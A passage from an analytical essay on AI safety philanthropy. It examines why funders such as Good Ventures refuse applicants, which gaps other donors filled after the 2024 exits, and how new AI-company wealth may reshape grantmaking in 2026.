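A new applicant who blames the donors for a refusal will be wrong about 98 percent of the time, which is close to what Muehlhauser said, while an established grantee will be wrong half the time. Across both groups, the donors are the reason in 35 of 930 cases, or just under 4 percent. That average is correct, but it would badly mislead the 30 grantees. Some of the ordinary explanations are less likely for them because the staff had already thought their work worth funding. The refusals that people argue about in public also tend to involve organizations that are already well known.

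Other evidence can help to narrow down the reason.

| Sign | What it points to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A published exclusion that covers the work | A rule that applies whatever the applicant's merits | Strong, unless the wording is vague |
| Referral to another funder | Staff see promise, but their own funder is a poor fit | Fairly strong if staff picked out this applicant; weak if they refer nearly everyone |
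| A final grant | A planned withdrawal, more than a sudden loss of trust | Moderate, but it doesn't show whether staff or donors wanted to withdraw |
| Staff praise without money | A donor's objection, a high funding bar or a shortage of staff | Weak by itself |
| Later reversal | A change in the funder's rules or circumstances | Fairly strong for a whole area; weak for one applicant, who may have improved |
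| Refusal by several independent funders | A weakness in the plan or the team | Moderate; weak if the funders share donors, advisers or rumors |

Staff praise is the easiest sign to overrate. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a commenter named five well-regarded organizations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave four innocent reasons why a group his staff admired might still be short of money. It might want other funders, whose money was scarcer. It might be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet the funding bar. Its needs might have grown since its last grant, or its request might be in a queue that nobody had time to process. Julian Hazell, who left Muehlhauser's team in early 2026, had regularly seen proposals that plausibly met the bar get rejected or delayed because too few staff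 were available to evaluate them.

Praise in a refusal can still be informative when donors were already a likely reason for it. Suppose staff praise 60 percent of the applicants whom donors block and 10 percent of the other applicants who are refused. Of the 900 new applicants, 100 receive praise, and donors blocked 12 percent of those, compared with about 86 percent of the established grantees who receive praise. A new applicant who gets a warm refusal should therefore think that the work probably fell short, while an established grantee should think that the donors probably objected.

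Several refusals are stronger evidence of a weak project than one refusal only if the funders decide independently. If each funder refuses 95 percent of weak projects and 70 percent of good ones, one refusal is about 1.4 times as likely for a weak project as for a good one, and three independent refusals are about 2.5 times as likely. If the second and third funders only copied the first, the ratio for all three refusals is still 1.4.

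For digital minds research, the public evidence all points to the donors' rule: a public exclusion, an appeal to other donors and a later reversal. An applicant in that field who heard nothing in 2024 had good reason to blame that rule. The Center for AI Policy's case looks different because many funders turned it down and some stated their doubts. For PauseAI US, the limited public evidence doesn't favor any one reason.

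## The gaps left for other donors

When Good Ventures left several areas in 2024, it hoped other donors would take up some of the work. One participant in the discussion that followed pointed out that donors who believed in the abandoned projects could now do more good with each dollar, because the best of those projects had lost their largest funder.

The funding that Good Ventures announced it would end came to at most roughly $29 million a year. That includes work on shrimp and wild animals, so the AI-related part was smaller. Neither Good Ventures nor its adviser published a figure for each area.

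| Area | Known loss | Who stepped in | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $1.3 million a year for LessWrong and new projects | Mostly private individuals, plus Jaan Tallinn | A new appeal for money every year |
| Digital minds work | Unknown | Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and, since October 2025, possibly Good Ventures | Few known long-term commitments |
| Right-of-center AI policy work | Unknown | Donors advised by Open Philanthropy; Public First Action | A shortage of conservative donors |
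| Macrostrategy | Unknown | Nobody in particular | Unknown |

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone publishes enough about its finances for outsiders to track its funding. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant had given LessWrong and new projects about $1.3 million a year. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, published in November 2024, Oliver Habryka asked the public for about $3 million for the next 12 months. Lightcone then had around $200,000 in the bank, less than four weeks of spending at that rate.

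Lightcone needed more money than the old grant had supplied, partly because of Lighthaven, a former hotel it had bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. It owed $1 million a year in mortgage interest and had put off the 2024 payment, so it had to find the money for both years' interest in 2025.

Lightcone used about $3.1 million of donations in 2025, spending $1.7 million on LessWrong and other projects, $1 million on the late interest, and $400,000 on Lighthaven's losses. Most of its donors were private individuals. Tallinn had contributed $513,500 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026), though the site could only partly verify the record.

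Other donors more than replaced the grant in dollars, but Lightcone now had to appeal for money every year instead of relying on a two-year commitment. In late 2025 Habryka said it needed about $2 million for 2026, and that he expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven if he couldn't raise $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5 percent to the first $2.6 million of donations, or at most $325,000. Lightcone was still starting new projects in mid-2026, so it presumably raised enough.

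It is also uncertain how much of the old grant Lightcone would have kept if Good Ventures had stayed. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote in 2024 that Good Ventures withdrew before the staff had decided whether to keep funding it, or how generously. Rose thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety, but guessed that the value of extra money fell faster at Lightcone than at many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10, which Rose called "a very made-up number".

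Open Philanthropy's exit did not directly reduce funding for Manifund or the Manifest conference, which had never received its money, according to someone involved in them. Habryka had largely given up Lightspeed Grants after the 2023 cuts, but it now has a successor, Lightcone Commons. It uses software that his team and others developed to distribute over $100 million through Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Funders on the platform cannot block each other's grants, and 501(c)(4) groups, companies and individuals can all apply.

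Tallinn promised $10 million to the platform's first round on the condition that others put in another $10 million. The other donors on the tentative list accounted for a little over $14 million, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Without him, the total would have been about $9.3 million, just short of Tallinn's condition. The platform, founded by the most persistent critic of the 2024 exits, therefore needed Moskovitz's money, or somebody else's, to start at full size. Moskovitz still controls where his share goes, and his participation doesn't show that he would fund LessWrong again.

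### Digital minds, conservative policy and macrostrategy

Rethink Priorities lost a donor that had supported much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months, in addition to any funding it lost for digital sentience. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, soon committed to sustaining the insect work through 2026. By late 2024, the group had raised some money for digital sentience but had no long-term commitments, and one staff member worried most about what would happen after the next year or two.

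Digital minds work now has more possible funders. Longview has a Digital Minds Fund, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists AI welfare among Macroscopic Ventures' three AI priorities. Macroscopic gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026, but the bulletin doesn't break these figures down by subject. Even a tenth of the 2026 budget would be a lot for a field where Longview's typical grants start at $50,000.

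The gap in right-of-center AI policy work is harder to measure, because Muehlhauser and Habryka never agreed on whether there was one. If there was, Public First Action's project and Good Ventures' change of policy have probably narrowed it. Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which may help it find promising groups. But a conservative group may prefer not to depend on a donor known for supporting Democrats.

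Of these gaps, macrostrategy has the least evidence of new funding, and no donor seems to have taken it up the way The Navigation Fund took up insects. Habryka had hoped to build an "FHI of the West", modeled on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but in late 2025 he said he was still thinking about it and that the label was probably wrong. Tallinn may be the most likely donor. He has funded causes as varied as longevity research and legal rights for rivers, so futurism is unlikely to put him off.

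### The 2025 appeal for more funders

Good Ventures reopened some of these areas on October 1, 2025. The next day its adviser, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which argued for more donors.

It began with strong grants that fell outside Good Ventures' scope. It gave the example of conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy, so Open Philanthropy evidently didn't expect the previous day's announcement to solve that problem.

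It also argued that policy groups need a variety of funders, because their donors affect who will listen to them. So it mostly advised donors on their own giving to AI safety instead of pooling their money in one fund.

More unusually for a funder, it admitted that its staff had made mistakes that other donors could correct. It had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI made technical safety research more valuable, and was now "playing catch-up". In the meantime, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, run by JueYan Zhang, had independently supported some of that research. That fund is small (it made $10 million in grants in 2025, according to the bulletin), which suggests that an independent donor can be useful with far less money than Good Ventures has.

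The last argument was that the whole field had too little money. Philanthropists spent roughly $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023. Open Philanthropy estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million. This argument is the weakest of the four, because a small total doesn't show that the next dollar would do much good. That also depends on having people ready to spend it well.

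Open Philanthropy concluded that it could typically recommend grants to other donors that were "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Marginal grants are those that only just meet the funding bar, so the estimate does not apply to Good Ventures' average grant.

Open Philanthropy attributed the range to the four arguments together but published no calculation behind it. One mechanism it described can be checked. Many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. If a group limits Good Ventures to about half its budget, each dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

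Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something else, so this doesn't double the value of the outsider's donation. Suppose the group does *v* times as much good per dollar as a marginal Good Ventures grant. The outsider's dollar brings the group two dollars, worth 2*v*, and takes one dollar, worth 1, away from a marginal grant. The donation therefore adds 2*v* − 1.

| Value of the group's work (*v*) | Value added by one outside dollar |
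|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |

If the group is no better than a marginal grant, the outsider gains nothing from the match. To reach the range of two to five, the group has to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as a marginal grant, which is plausible for an organization that Open Philanthropy considers one of its best. When Good Ventures refuses a project outright, there is no match, so the project has to be two to five times as good as a marginal grant. That is also plausible, because a donor who rules out an area leaves even the best projects in it unfunded.

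Still, these judgements come from staff at an organization that was trying to attract donors. The advantage should also shrink as new donors fund the best of what is left.

Open Philanthropy aimed the appeal at people who could give at least $250,000 a year. It offered them a custom list of grants and help evaluating others, and it was already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. It thought the wider market was large. Three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires had given away less than 5 percent of their wealth, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and many donors said they were not confident they could find outstanding opportunities.

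### How much other money moved?

In 2024 Muehlhauser said that his colleagues moved tens of millions of dollars from other donors in a year, while Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Habryka also thought most projects that staff liked but Good Ventures wouldn't fund never got their money, though he was less sure of this and said it wouldn't surprise him if 60 percent of referrals succeeded.

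The two headline claims can both be true. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. If other donors gave $30 million a year, that would be "tens of millions" but only about 5 percent of the total.

Later figures show that Habryka's 95 percent was too high by a simple count. Coefficient Giving reported over $100 million from other donors in 2024, about 15 percent of the total, and more than twice as much in 2025 by mid-November. Berger called the early results surprisingly successful.

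He offered to bet that Good Ventures' share for 2024 would be above 90 percent by his own count, which left out money that the donors would have given anyway. Using the published figures, he would win if Open Philanthropy deserved credit for less than about 63 percent of the outside money. He guessed that it deserved about half the credit for one large joint project, apparently the lead poisoning fund. If that held for all the outside money, Good Ventures' share would be about 92 percent. The bet would have been hard to settle because nobody can measure the credit precisely.

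Where the money went matters more for AI safety groups. When Open Philanthropy changed its name, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, "mostly toward global health causes". So less than half went to everything else, including AI, biosecurity and farm animals. Muehlhauser's figure of tens of millions a year is consistent with that.

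It might even have been enough to cover everything Good Ventures dropped, but outside donors have their own preferences, and Muehlhauser's figure included organizations that Good Ventures was still funding. A million dollars that helps a think tank diversify its funding is useful, but it doesn't help a digital minds researcher who has lost a grant.

The pool of possible donors has since grown. By 2026 Coefficient Giving was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give away, according to Muehlhauser's team in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient Giving gave no total for these funders' grants.

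### Pledges and grants in late 2026

In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* predicted that donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps in AI safety better within a couple of years. Two years later, more money is in sight. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that Anthropic had gone public on November 19, 2026, and that charities were preparing to expand in the hope of a windfall. Very little of that money has reached anyone yet.

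| Source | Headline sum | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80 percent of their shares, about $112 billion | Pledged; recipients and dates undecided |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5 percent of the company, about $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation | Announced; recipients undecided in late October |
| OpenAI Foundation | A stake worth about $130 billion | About $130 million in grants announced by mid-2026, for all causes |
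| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | $108 million base; $52 million conditional |

By mid-2026, the OpenAI Foundation's grants came to about 0.1% of its stake, far short of the $1 billion it planned to spend that year. According to the bulletin, only two people worked on its AI safety grants, and there was no general way to apply. OpenAI, the company, has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an international fund for independent research, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is less than a twentieth of Resolution's grant.

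Anthropic's fund may do little for independent AI safety groups even once it starts paying out. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects much of its safety and interpretability research to continue inside the company, and that it named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use for the fund. Anthropic's employees may be a more promising source of funding. The company matched early hires' donations three to one, so an employee who gave $1 million directed $4 million, and it says about half of its staff take part in donation matching.

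Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the field's established funder, rather than from the new wealth. The grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has ever made for AI safety, and it pays for technical research, which Good Ventures never stopped supporting. Part of the money depends on how many people Resolution can hire and how much computing power it needs. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first. The 2025 appeal was meant to reduce this kind of dependence. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results.

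Resolution could help with an older gap, because it plans to give away a small part of its grant, including to "shared community infrastructure" that it relies on. That could include Lightcone, which runs the AI Alignment Forum, where Resolution published the announcement. But Resolution hasn't named any recipients, and Coefficient Giving may have restricted the money.

The clearest growth outside Coefficient Giving is at Longview. According to the bulletin, the total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. It grew by $177 million in half a year, compared with a little over $60 million in all of 2025. Most of this is presumably money that donors have already agreed to give to particular organizations, unlike a founder's pledge. The bulletin doesn't name the donors, so some of the money could already come from AI fortunes.

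Giving away more money will also take more people. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worked as AI safety grantmakers. To give away $1 billion a year, each would have to direct $17 million to $33 million. If Anthropic's founders gave away 1 percent of their pledged shares each year, all of it to AI safety, they would add another $1.1 billion. A grantmaker under that pressure has good reason to prefer one $20 million grant to a hundred small ones, and most of the work Good Ventures left was small.

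Coefficient Giving is trying to help organizations grow now so that they can use the new money well when it arrives. This should help its existing grantees most. An organization that Good Ventures excluded in 2024 has had less chance to grow and may look less ready for a large grant.

Lightcone has the best chance of being rescued without a grantmaker. Many Anthropic employees know LessWrong, and one reader of Lightcone's 2025 appeal asked whether a few of them might soon cover the whole budget. A single donor with $50 million could pay $2 million a year for 25 years. LessWrong would then depend on shareholders of a company its users often criticize, and some users might prefer the annual appeals.

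New donors are more likely to share the funding of digital minds work than to take it over, because Longview, Macroscopic and Good Ventures are all now open to it. Macrostrategy is cheap enough for one enthusiastic donor to revive, but someone first has to find the researchers and judge their proposals.

For conservative AI policy groups, money from Anthropic could be worse than money from Good Ventures. Olson reported that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, had mocked the "insane beliefs" about charity held by Anthropic's people. The company's fund also won't pay for lobbying. A group trying to persuade Republicans to regulate AI would do better with a donor Republicans already trust. Neither company's stock market wealth is likely to produce many such donors.
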